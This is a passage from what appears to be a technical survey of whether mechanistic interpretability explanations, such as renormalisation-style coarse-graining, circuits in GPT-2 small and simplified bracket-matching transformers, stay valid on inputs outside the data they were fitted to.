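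Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under this procedure, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same. If a change of scale by a factor $\ell$ multiplies the quantity by $\ell^\gamma$, these cases correspond to positive, negative and zero $\gamma$. Anyone who needs only the coarse list can ignore how lopsided the original numbers were, but not their mean. Lists that start with very different distributions also end up with nearly the same bell-shaped one, a convergence physicists call universality.

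This depends on the numbers being independent. If every number in the list is a copy of the first, each round just multiplies the list by $\sqrt2$, and the skewness never shrinks. A change in the data that introduces correlations can therefore make a previously negligible detail matter.

Physicists can coarse-grain a magnet by summing over every second atom on a square grid. This gives an exact coarse description, but distant atoms now interact directly. Dropping those long-range interactions makes the description simple again, but only approximate.

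*Renormalization Redux*, an early post, compares this process to an image classifier in which curve detectors in early layers feed cat detectors in later ones.

### Cutoffs from training and cutoffs from tools

Coarse-graining needs a cutoff. The agenda distinguishes an implicit cutoff, which training leaves in the network, from an explicit one, which an analyst imposes with a tool.

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, found what looks like an implicit cutoff in a small network trained to add two numbers modulo 29. Researchers already knew that such a network solves the task by representing the numbers as sine and cosine waves. Lin calculated the network's empirical neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for every pair of inputs, how similarly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns across the inputs,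 and each has an eigenvalue that measures its strength.

Sorted by size, the eigenvalues drop sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th, so Lin did not have to choose where to cut. Each block of 56 has room for exactly two families of waves, because a family has 28 waves, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies. The first block matched the waves for the two input numbers, and the second matched those for their sum and difference. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.54 for one of the inputs and the second scored 26.53 for the sum.

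However, the first block already matched the input waves before training, which Lin traces to the network's architecture and input encoding. Only the second block came to match its waves during training. So a sharp drop in the eigenvalues doesn't by itself show that training put a cutoff there.

A sparse autoencoder has an explicit cutoff, because a researcher chooses the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary might contain one direction for legal text, while a larger one might have separate directions for contracts and statutes, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, the legal text direction stops responding to contracts once a narrower direction covers them, so someone who relied on it would miss the contracts.

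According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), studies of toy models generally find that ordinary autoencoders recover the true features in favourable conditions, but fail through splitting and absorption when the features form a hierarchy. Newer designs try to learn the hierarchy. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) note that earlier methods looked for pairs of directions in which the narrow "child" is active only when the broader "parent" is. They added a condition on how parent and child together reconstruct the activations, and their method found parent-child pairs considerably better than existing autoencoders did.

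Another design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, and the smallest ones learn broad features first. The agenda's proponents take this as evidence that networks themselves organise features from coarse to fine. It is at most suggestive, because a small dictionary that has to reconstruct as much as possible would tend to favour broad features anyway, so the order could come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

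### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose an analyst wants to explain how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests. The proposed procedure takes a set of features, such as directions in the activations, and a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, with a cutoff. It also needs at least one observable, a measurable quantity that the explanation must preserve, and an error budget for it. Here the observable could be the probability of refusal, with a budget of two percentage points.

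The procedure should return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they affect refusal, and a bound on the influence of everything it left out. The ranking applies only to the chosen observable, in this case refusal, so a feature that ranks low may still be essential to the chatbot's grammar.

The guarantee its proponents want is that, given the coarse description, changes confined to the neglected directions cannot move observable $X$ by more than $\varepsilon$. With $c$ for the coarse variables, $f$ for the neglected ones and $\delta$ for a change in the latter, this is

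$$|X(c, f+\delta) - X(c, f)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every permitted } \delta.$$

The size of the permitted changes $\delta$ must be limited, because even a slight sensitivity could exceed the budget if $\delta$ were large enough. For example, if each unit of $\delta$ can change the probability of refusal by at most 0.1 percentage points, then changes of up to 20 units stay within the budget. The inequality is a version of the condition on interventions in the first section, where the set $I$ contains all permitted changes to the neglected directions.

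This is a worst-case guarantee, which is more than physicists' truncation errors usually provide. The agenda's proponents think a more reasonable first goal is a probabilistic guarantee, such as one that holds for 99% of inputs drawn from some distribution. That would be useful for ordinary traffic but much less so against an attacker, who would look for the other 1%.

### Independence between scales

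To get such a guarantee, the agenda relies on a property it calls hierarchical conditional independence. Once the coarse variables are known, the fine ones should add almost nothing to a prediction of the observable:

$$P(X \mid c, f) \approx P(X \mid c).$$

The air in a car tyre has this property. An engineer who knows the air's pressure and temperature can predict how the tyre carries a load, and knowing the position of each molecule would not improve the prediction.

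In the circuit for naming who receives an object, fine details seem to affect the answer even after the coarse variables are fixed. The snack experiment by Zhang and colleagues indicated that the gift is one such detail.

Independence measured on a dataset is also weaker than the guarantee. In the first section's puzzle of two inputs that always match, a coarse description could keep the idle input $x_2$, discard $x_1$ and still satisfy the independence condition perfectly, since $x_1$ adds nothing to a prediction based on $x_2$. But changing $x_1$ alone would flip the output. An analyst therefore has to perturb the neglected directions as well as observe them. The agenda suggests doing this, for instance by perturbing the low-eigenvalue directions of a kernel and checking that the observable stays within its budget, though such a test covers only the perturbations tried.

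### No agreed scale

Physicists measure scale by quantities with units, such as length or energy, but activations have no units, so nothing comparable determines how to rescale them after each renormalisation step. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, write that the field lacks a precise notion of scale, let alone a standard one.

*Renormalization Redux* names several candidates for the scale: the network's width (the number of units in a layer), its depth, and some characteristic scale of the data. It leaves open how these are related. The direction of the scale is also disputed. One reader of another early post thought the proposal had the direction backwards, because a network that learns to classify images discards noise, so its representation should become coarser. The reply was that training can add finer structure, while the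 change from layer to layer can be described as either simplification or refinement.

A further difficulty is that the eigenvalues of many kernels fall gradually. Peraza Coppola and colleagues study networks in which the $k$th eigenvalue follows a power law,

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a value the proponents use in one illustration, the thousand strongest patterns leave out about 22% of the total, and the ten thousand strongest leave out 14%. With $\alpha = 1$, the thousand strongest leave out only 0.06%. A cutoff at a thousand patterns would be sensible only with $\alpha = 1$, but neither spectrum has a sharp drop like the ones Lin found. The proponents accept that networks lack the gaps of many orders of magnitude that make effective theories work so well in physics.

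### Unclear locality

In many materials, an atom interacts mainly with its neighbours, so physicists can average over distant atoms without losing much. But an attention head can connect any two words in a passage, however far apart. One proponent has conceded that a theory of attention would be non-local with respect to the input, but thought this would change the kind of renormalisation needed rather than rule it out. Researchers may also find a better measure of closeness, such as how strongly two features affect each other.

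The interaction that Peraza Coppola and colleagues add to their network theory is not local, so it has no single exponent $\gamma$. Different contributions to the same calculation scale with exponents between $\gamma - 1$ and $\gamma$, a range they call a scaling interval. The interaction is irrelevant if $\gamma$ is below zero and relevant if $\gamma$ is above one. In between, some of its effects may grow while others shrink, so the usual classification doesn't settle whether it is safe to neglect.

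### Negligible on which data?

The mass of the W boson is the same in every experiment, so a limit based on it carries over from one experiment to the next. But the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a network's kernel depend on the distribution of inputs, so a limit based on them may not carry over when that distribution changes.

Suppose a network outputs $z_1 + 3z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two features. In the test data, $z_1$ is typically about 1 and $z_2$ about 0.01, so an explanation that leaves out $z_2$, the feature with the smaller effect on the output, has an error of only 0.03. On new data where $z_2$ is about 1, the same omission causes an error of 3, which is larger than the contribution of the feature the explanation kept, even though the network's weights haven't changed. In real networks, the active directions can also rotate under distribution shift (see the later section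 on sparse autoencoders).

A bound of the kind the agenda seeks could still help here if it specifies the permitted changes in absolute terms. With an error budget of 0.1, the explanation in this example holds whenever $z_2$ is between about −0.033 and 0.033. An operator could measure $z_2$ on each new input and stop relying on the explanation outside that range. The neglected directions would then signal when the explanation breaks down. But this requires knowing how strongly the output depends on them, which is much harder to determine in a language model with billions of weights than in a formula with two terms.

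Some variables shrink under coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. Physicists call these dangerously irrelevant. The agenda lists them among the ways its procedure could fail, along with a wrongly chosen scale, cutoff or notion of relevance. All four would appear as an observable that changes too much when fine detail is discarded, so researchers would need further tests to tell them apart.

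### What plays the part of the regulator?

A field theorist who commented on *Renormalization Redux* asked what the regulator was and what justified it. In renormalisation, a regulator keeps sums finite, and physicists absorb its arbitrary effects into constants that they measure. The commenter suspected that some quantities in the post, such as one divided by the width, might instead be used to count the terms of an expansion.

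The authors replied that they were also thinking of lattices, where a rule for grouping neighbouring points replaces the regulator and physicists have a lot of freedom in choosing that rule. For networks, one such rule treats each layer as a coarse-graining step. They suggested the ratio of depth to width and a scale in the data as possible cutoffs, and said that how the two work together needs more research. This seems a fair description of the state of the theory, but it does not justify either choice of cutoff. A physicist can defend a momentum cutoff by pointing out that the theory is valid only at low energies, but there is no comparable argument for networks yet.

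Another commenter pointed out that calculations about networks are often too complicated to be useful but do not become infinite. In this commenter's view, the harder problem is that nothing inside a network indicates what matters. Even its predictions of the next word are too detailed a standard, since an explanation might reasonably ignore a tangent if the chatbot then returns to the subject. The 2026 agenda partly answers this by requiring the analyst to name the observables, but the guarantee then covers only those named.

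A third commenter doubted that methods for large, fairly uniform systems could handle specialised parts, and asked what field theory could do with a complete chemical scan of a tiger. The reply gave the example of semiconductors, which are regular crystals with scattered impurities. Physicists can treat the few nearest impurities individually and all the distant ones as statistical noise. Similarly, an explanation of one behaviour might consist of a few specific circuits and a statistical background for the rest of the network.

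The proposal also includes a modest first step. Interpretability researchers often report only the average error of an explanation. They could instead model whatever the explanation leaves out as random noise with measured correlations. This would improve on an average because the noise model would predict how errors vary and which ones occur together. But the noise model would be fitted to particular data, so it could still fail under distribution shift.

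*Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*, another post from the same circle, imagines a stronger result. In some disordered materials, physicists can show that distant details affect a small region only through a few summary quantities. A corresponding theorem for language models might be that a model completes a sentence in the same way as similar sentences, apart from small and simple differences. Such a theorem would give the explanation a domain of validity. The post disclaims belief in the particular model it sketches, and presents it only as evidence that such theories can exist. It also notes that physicists generally assume that a system is renormalisable rather than prove it.

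### What researchers have worked out so far

The most complete calculations concern very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, and under suitable training, the outputs of many randomly initialised networks follow a Gaussian distribution, which makes the mathematics manageable. Peraza Coppola and colleagues give the fraction of each pattern that such a network learns on average:

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \kappa/P},$$

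where $P$ is the number of training examples and $\kappa$ is the amount of noise in training. The network learns half of a pattern whose eigenvalue equals $\kappa/P$, 91% of one whose eigenvalue is ten times larger and 9% of one whose eigenvalue is ten times smaller. The amount of data therefore sets a cutoff, but a gradual one. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the fall from 91% to 9% stretches over a 46-fold range of $k$.

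*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses this kind of cutoff. It removes the patterns that the network cannot learn, adjusts the theory of the rest to compensate, and recovers the known power laws for how error falls with more data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add the rescaling step, which lets them classify disturbances as relevant or irrelevant. They also add a weak interaction between patterns, of a kind that finite width or a different training objective could produce. As the amount of data grows, networks with different interactions approach the same simple Gaussian case, a form of universality.

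These are real uses of renormalisation and include both of its steps. However, the results describe the learning curves of weakly non-linear networks, averaged over many possible training sets. They do not identify the parts of a trained network that produce a behaviour, or bound an explanation's error on a given input.

Lin's work is closer to interpretability. In a one-layer transformer trained on the same clock arithmetic, the leading kernel patterns again matched the waves the network uses. Lin then applied the kernel to Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model, using 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. For 14 grammatical features, such as whether the next word is a noun, Lin looked for the kernel pattern that best separated passages with the feature from those without it. The kernel did better than principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in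 which activations vary most, on 13 of the 14.

Lin did not change the patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changed, so the results are correlations. The theory that inspired the method applies only to networks whose weights barely move during training, and none of Lin's three models is of that kind. Lin describes the extension to realistic models as a speculation that happened to work in these cases.

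None of this work provides an $\varepsilon$ bound for a trained language model. The agenda's proponents expect a rich analogy with physics, but do not claim that networks are strictly renormalisable. They concede that finding a network's natural scales is largely a matter of experiment, and that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones. They plan to start with a toy model trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, and to build a general tool from what they learn. Researchers could deliberately change the input distribution of such a model and check whether the neglected directions stay negligible.

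## A language-model circuit tested on prompts its explanation rules out

Researchers have already changed the inputs this way for the best-known circuit in a language model, which names who receives an object in GPT-2 small. The circuit's explanation is a three-step algorithm, so it is easy to write sentences that the algorithm gets wrong. The full network still completes most of them correctly, though less confidently than usual, and the circuit does better than the full network when run on its own.

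### The algorithm and the circuit

The task, indirect object identification, is to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The right name's score minus the wrong name's averaged 3.56. The scores are logarithmic, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

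The proposed algorithm finds all the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the remaining name. The three groups of heads described in the first section carry out these steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads record where the first "John" was. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) copy this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs the name-mover heads' attention to "Mary".

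Each head belongs to the circuit only at particular words. The duplicate-token heads, for example, belong to it only at the second "John". To run the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced all other head activations with their averages over sentences from the same template in which all three names were different. The circuit's average lead was then 3.10, the source of the 87% in the first section.

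Their own checks already showed that the account was incomplete. When they disabled all the name-mover heads, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network differently. Removing one such group left the circuit's lead and the full network's lead 3.09 apart, almost as much as the network's original lead.

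### Sentences that repeat both names

If the network suppresses repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it more likely to answer incorrectly. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something to someone. For comparison, they inserted a similar sentence about John instead.

| Sentences | Average lead of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
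|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| With an extra mention of John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| With an extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The extra sentence did no harm when it was about John, so the repetition of "Mary" must have caused the drop. The explanation had correctly predicted a weakness on inputs outside the original templates. Wang and colleagues add that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

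Taken literally, the algorithm removes both names and leaves no answer, yet the network still preferred the right name about 77% of the time. A looser version, in which repetition makes a name less likely without ruling it out, predicts that the right name's lead will shrink but not by how much.

In *Adaptive circuit behavior and generalization in mechanistic interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on two kinds of prompt that the algorithm should be unable to solve because they repeat the indirect object as well as the subject. The full network's performance dropped, but the circuit still performed well. The heads largely kept their roles, and the network reused all of the circuit's components on the new prompts, adding only some input connections.

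They named the cause S2 hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject. In the full network, duplicate detection works on both names. Wang and colleagues had noticed that on such prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which reduces support for both names. The circuit, however, includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John". Their activations at the second "Mary" fall outside the circuit, so they are replaced with averages from sentences without the repetition. This removes the evidence that "Mary" occurs twice, and the S-inhibition heads then attend mainly to "John".

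The isolated circuit therefore has an easier problem than the network. A researcher who already knew which name was the subject chose the positions at which the circuit includes each head, and on these prompts that choice reveals part of the answer.

### Three different ranges

The algorithm, the circuit and the network can each work on a different range of prompts. The algorithm gives an answer only when one of the two names is repeated and the other is not. The network usually finds the right name even when both are repeated. The circuit finds it more reliably than the network does, so it is a poor description of the network on those prompts.

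Suppose the circuit kept its original lead of 3.10 on sentences where the network's lead is 1.23. It would do the task very well, but its lead would differ from the network's by 1.87, compared with 0.46 on the original sentences. With a tolerance of 0.5, the original sentences would be inside the explanation's domain on average, and the new ones would be well outside it. Anyone who recorded only whether the circuit gave the right name would wrongly conclude that the new sentences were inside the domain.

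Setting the tolerance as a difference is safer than setting it as a ratio. The circuit in this example recovers 252% of the network's lead, which looks alarming, but a ratio can look that way even when little is wrong. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined sentences on which a circuit's relative error was very large, in one case about 20 times the size of the effect it was supposed to reproduce. The largest relative errors mostly came from sentences to which the full network barely responded, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller on those sentences.

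The stated conditions also need to include the source of the replacement activations. In an online discussion of their work on circuit tests, Miller and colleagues argued that the choice of ablation determines which task the circuit performs. They also agreed with a reader that "mean ablation" is underspecified without the data used to compute the mean. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found an example in the circuit for Python documentation. In seven of its ten worst results, the replacement activations came from the same piece of code, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", although the word did not appear in the original input.

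Their test of the indirect object circuit used only eight gifts, and they suspected the circuit would do badly on others. Researchers have since used the circuit's intermediate variables to predict the network's own mistakes on this task (see the section on predicting failures).

### Different subcircuits with the same outputs

Even if a circuit did match the network's outputs on every new prompt, its explanation of the mechanism could still be wrong. This is easiest to see in a network small enough that one can check every possible subcircuit.

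One series of experiments used a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. The network computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs, and many were not contained in one another. Picking the smallest did not identify a single subcircuit, because some had the same number of connections but different wiring.

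The researchers then widened the range of inputs by adding noise and by multiplying them, so that (0, 1) became, for example, (0, 10), far outside anything in training. The two leading candidates still matched the full network too closely to choose between them.

They had trained this network on noisy inputs, which taught it roughly where the boundary between the two answers should lie. When they trained another network with almost no noise, its subcircuits behaved more differently from one another. One was better under noise, while another was better far from the training inputs. How far a subcircuit keeps agreeing with the full network may therefore depend on how that network was trained, although the researchers consider this only suggestive.

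When the researchers intervened on units shared by the network and a subcircuit, keeping the values within their normal range, one of the two leading candidates tracked the network slightly better than the other. Extreme values inside the subcircuits were uninformative, probably because the units saturate. For every candidate, setting units outside the subcircuit to extreme values changed the network's output, although those units were supposed to be irrelevant. A subcircuit can therefore predict outputs over a wide domain but predict the effects of interventions only over a much narrower one.

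This also happens in larger networks. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared automatic methods for finding circuits on the indirect object task. One family of methods recovered the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, while another method found an equally faithful circuit with none of them. At least one of the two circuits must leave out heads that matter to the network, but we can't detect the omission from the faithfulness score.

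### Circuits for different wordings

Researchers find most circuits by averaging over many prompts, which can hide differences between the prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a separate circuit for each prompt. The method works backwards from the output. For each attention head that attends strongly to a word, it looks for a small set of incoming signals whose removal would make that attention collapse, then does the same for the heads that sent those signals.

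The prompts used two orders of names and 15 wordings of the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct groups according to whether the recipient's name came first or second, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits fell into smaller groups according to the wording. A statement of the domain would therefore need to mention name order for GPT-2 small and wording for Pythia-160M.

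GPT-2 small used much of the same circuitry in both groups. The name-mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) appeared in both but received very different signals. When the recipient's name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 used that mark to locate the name. When the recipient's name came first, this cue was useless, and the head relied on more general signs of parallel structure.

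If this is right, the published algorithm leaves out something that the network uses on half of the test sentences. But the descriptions of the signals are tentative. One language model wrote them and another judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their description fitted. Franco and colleagues also traced only prompts that the model answered correctly.

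Translating the prompts had a similar effect. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. The components were largely the same across languages, but some signals between them were specific to one language.

Wu and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar results. They found circuits for individual sentences in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, predicting later years, and subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"). On all three tasks, the models used different circuits for different templates. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with the circuits for the other. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable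 because nobody can list every template.

They also tried models trained to have very few non-zero weights, hoping these would have to use one circuit for every template. The circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models. But the circuits for entirely different tasks also overlapped more, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for many purposes.

As a remedy, they propose defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. This would tie each explanation to its domain from the start, but they concede that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates share a circuit.

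### Do different circuits compute different things?

Low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that they do different things. Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common words, but the circuits were largely interchangeable. Their smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same result. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where ablations had already confirmed that these two rules used different components, the tests found different circuits that did different things.

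Part of the disagreement arises because Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the structure, while Wu and colleagues changed the structure. In both cases, the better test is to find a circuit on one kind of prompt and run it on another. In one worrying example, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another, and the model then favoured singular verbs.

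Other transfer results are more encouraging. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested an agreement circuit on sentences in which a phrase separates the subject from the verb. The circuit scored 83% on the original template and between 81% and 88% on most of six altered versions. The exception was a version with an adverb just before the verb, where the circuit failed. It also worked with subjects and verbs it had not been fitted to. Activations from more complex templates worked in the simplest template, but not the other way round.

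Comparisons of circuit overlap also need a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that grade text on a scale. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits before and after rewording the instructions overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65–70%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a fresh sample did. Renaming the labels in the prompt as well lowered the overlap to 39–56% in one set of results.

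*Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits for single questions with the circuit for the whole task, and found that 30–50% of the connections in the single-question circuits also appeared in the task circuit. So a task-level circuit may miss much of what a search finds for any one question, though some of the difference is probably noise from the search.

### When the behaviour fails too

In all of these cases the model could still do the task on most of the new prompts. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied a change of format that many models cannot handle. They gave 13 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 sums in digits and in words. For each model, they found the 1% of units that contributed most to its answers in each format and compared the two sets. They measured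 contributions to the answer the model gave, right or wrong, because a circuit for the right answer would not describe a model that usually answers incorrectly.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the units in one set are also in the other. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit shares far more units with the digit circuit than expected by chance.

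Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish (0.58). The Italian correlation, 0.47, was not statistically significant with only 13 models.

De Varda and colleagues then looked at individual sums. When the model barely used the circuit for digits on a sum written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong, so low use is a fairly reliable warning of an error. When it used the circuit heavily, it was more likely to be right but could still fail for other reasons.

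This warning is about the model's answers, and the explanation could fail separately. De Varda and colleagues identified which units were active but not what algorithm they carry out, so the same units could work differently in two formats, as head 9.9 does in GPT-2 small. The model's uncertainty about its next word was a simpler warning sign. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained about as much of the variation in correctness as circuit use did in English (11.9% against 11.0%), and considerably more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). Circuit use still added some information in all three languages, but de Varda and colleagues do not yet have a theory of when its relationship with correctness should hold.

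## Small transformers that agree in training and diverge on new inputs

Researchers can write down several rules that fit a training set of bracket strings, then build inputs on which those rules disagree. They can also train hundreds of small networks on these strings, which would be too expensive with large language models. This lets them test how well an explanation based on strings like those in training holds on new ones.

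### Simplified copies that lose detail

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network simplified this way still behaves like the original on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to predict which type of bracket closes next in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep.

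The first layer roughly calculates the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The second layer uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that determine the second layer's attention, either by reducing them from 32 dimensions to a few or by replacing each with the nearest cluster centre. They fitted both methods to 1,000 training sequences.

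A simplified version of the network that kept only four dimensions reproduced nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unseen arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version disagreed with it far more often. The dimensions that vary most indicate whether the nesting depth is odd or even, while the exact depth depends on finer detail, so the simplified attention tended to miss the right bracket by an even number of positions. At depths 11 and 12, which are deeper than any in training, a version with eight dimensions did poorly while the original still succeeded. The discarded dimensions resemble the neglected directions in the renormalisation proposal, which matter little on one dataset and a lot on another.

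A third simplification, which used no data, gave all of the second layer's attention to the highest-scoring bracket. It matched the original network on unseen arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy there.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for an attention head that helps copy names used earlier in a program. When they reduced this head to 16 dimensions, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in unseen languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

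Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids, so they missed cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

### Strings on which two rules disagree

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's activations on familiar inputs show how it will treat unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Half of the training strings were properly nested and labeled true. The rest had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were labeled false, so a network can label every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each kind.

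The test strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Li and colleagues give the example `())()(`, where the depth after each bracket is 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0. There are three brackets of each kind, so the counting rule gives true. But the depth falls below zero at the third bracket, which has no opening bracket to match, and again at the fifth, so the nesting rule gives false.

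| String | Used in | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Training | True | True | True |
| `(()(((` | Training | False | False | True |
| `())()(` | Test | True | False | True |
| `)()(()` | Test | True | False | False |

The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in random starting weights, the order of training data and weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks unneeded weights. All 270 networks correctly labelled at least 99% of strings like those in their training data.

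Li and colleagues scored each network by the share of 1,000 test strings it labelled false. A network that only counts scores 0%, and one that always applies the nesting rule scores 100%. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had only one layer. Twenty-eight networks, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, but only three of them scored 100%. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the data, could move the score by more than 90 percentage points.

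When Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their answers, they saw a counting cluster, a nesting cluster and a small third one. They take this to support the view that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with no continuum in between. The data seem less clear-cut, since by one of their measures only 53% of the networks settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80%, and the third cluster accounts for little of the remainder.

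### A rule that appears only on new inputs

The 18 networks in the third cluster labelled a test string true if it started with an opening bracket and false if it started with a closing one. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings start with a closing bracket. They must have used more than this rule on familiar strings, where they were at least 99% accurate. The rule alone would be 75% accurate there, because it gets all the nested strings right but only half of the others.

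Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is a leftover circuit, which the network needed early in training and later learned to suppress on familiar inputs but not on new ones. Two observations fit this hypothesis. All 18 networks came from the 30 with one layer and no weight decay. Every one-layer network with weight decay, which would tend to remove an unneeded circuit, ended up counting. Most one-layer networks also appeared to go through a phase in training when they labelled test strings by the first bracket. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the networks' answers and training history rather than from the circuit itself.

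A single rule would also describe these 18 networks: answer true if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. Every nested string meets both conditions, and every false training string has unequal counts, so this rule makes no errors in training. Test strings always have equal counts, so the first bracket determines the answer. If this is right, the network does the same thing on all inputs and has nothing to suppress. The check on the first bracket could still be a leftover, because counting alone would have been enough in training. The two accounts predict the same answer for every possible string, so they can only be distinguished by examining the networks' internals.

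In either case, removing the check should change almost no answers on familiar strings. An explanation based only on counting would look complete on those strings but would be wrong on about 55% of the test strings. Its domain of validity would have to exclude strings that have equal counts and start with a closing bracket.

*Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) reports a loosely similar pattern in models trained on text. The type of attention a model uses gives it a preference, which a statistic of the training text overrides. The preference returns on text from other domains.

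### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule inside the networks, using only familiar strings. A network produces its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they measured how much each head attends from that marker to each bracket. Some heads' attention separates violations, positions where the depth is below zero, from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

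In `())()(`, the violations are the third and fifth brackets. A violation-detecting head attends more strongly to these two than to the others. Most hierarchical heads are a different type, called sign-matching. These attend more strongly to violations if the string ends below depth zero, and to the other positions if it doesn't. The example ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head should attend more strongly to the first, second, fourth and sixth brackets.

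No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled more than half of the test strings by the nesting rule. But 32% of the networks that followed the rule this often had no such head, so lacking the head was a less reliable sign of how a network would label the test strings than having it.

Li and colleagues compared this predictor with simpler ones on held-out networks, ranking the networks by how likely they were to be in the nesting cluster. The table gives the probability that a nesting network ranks above one of another kind, which is 50% for random guessing.

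| Information used | Familiar training settings | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 85% | 73% |
| Five attention statistics | 88% | 75% |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 95% | 54% |

Someone who has already seen networks with the same settings can best predict the rule by ignoring the activations. The attention patterns help when the settings are new. But the five statistics are simple quantities, such as the largest attention weight, that make no reference to nesting. They predicted the rule about as well as the hierarchical heads did, so the prediction doesn't require understanding what the heads are doing.

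### Ablating the attention patterns

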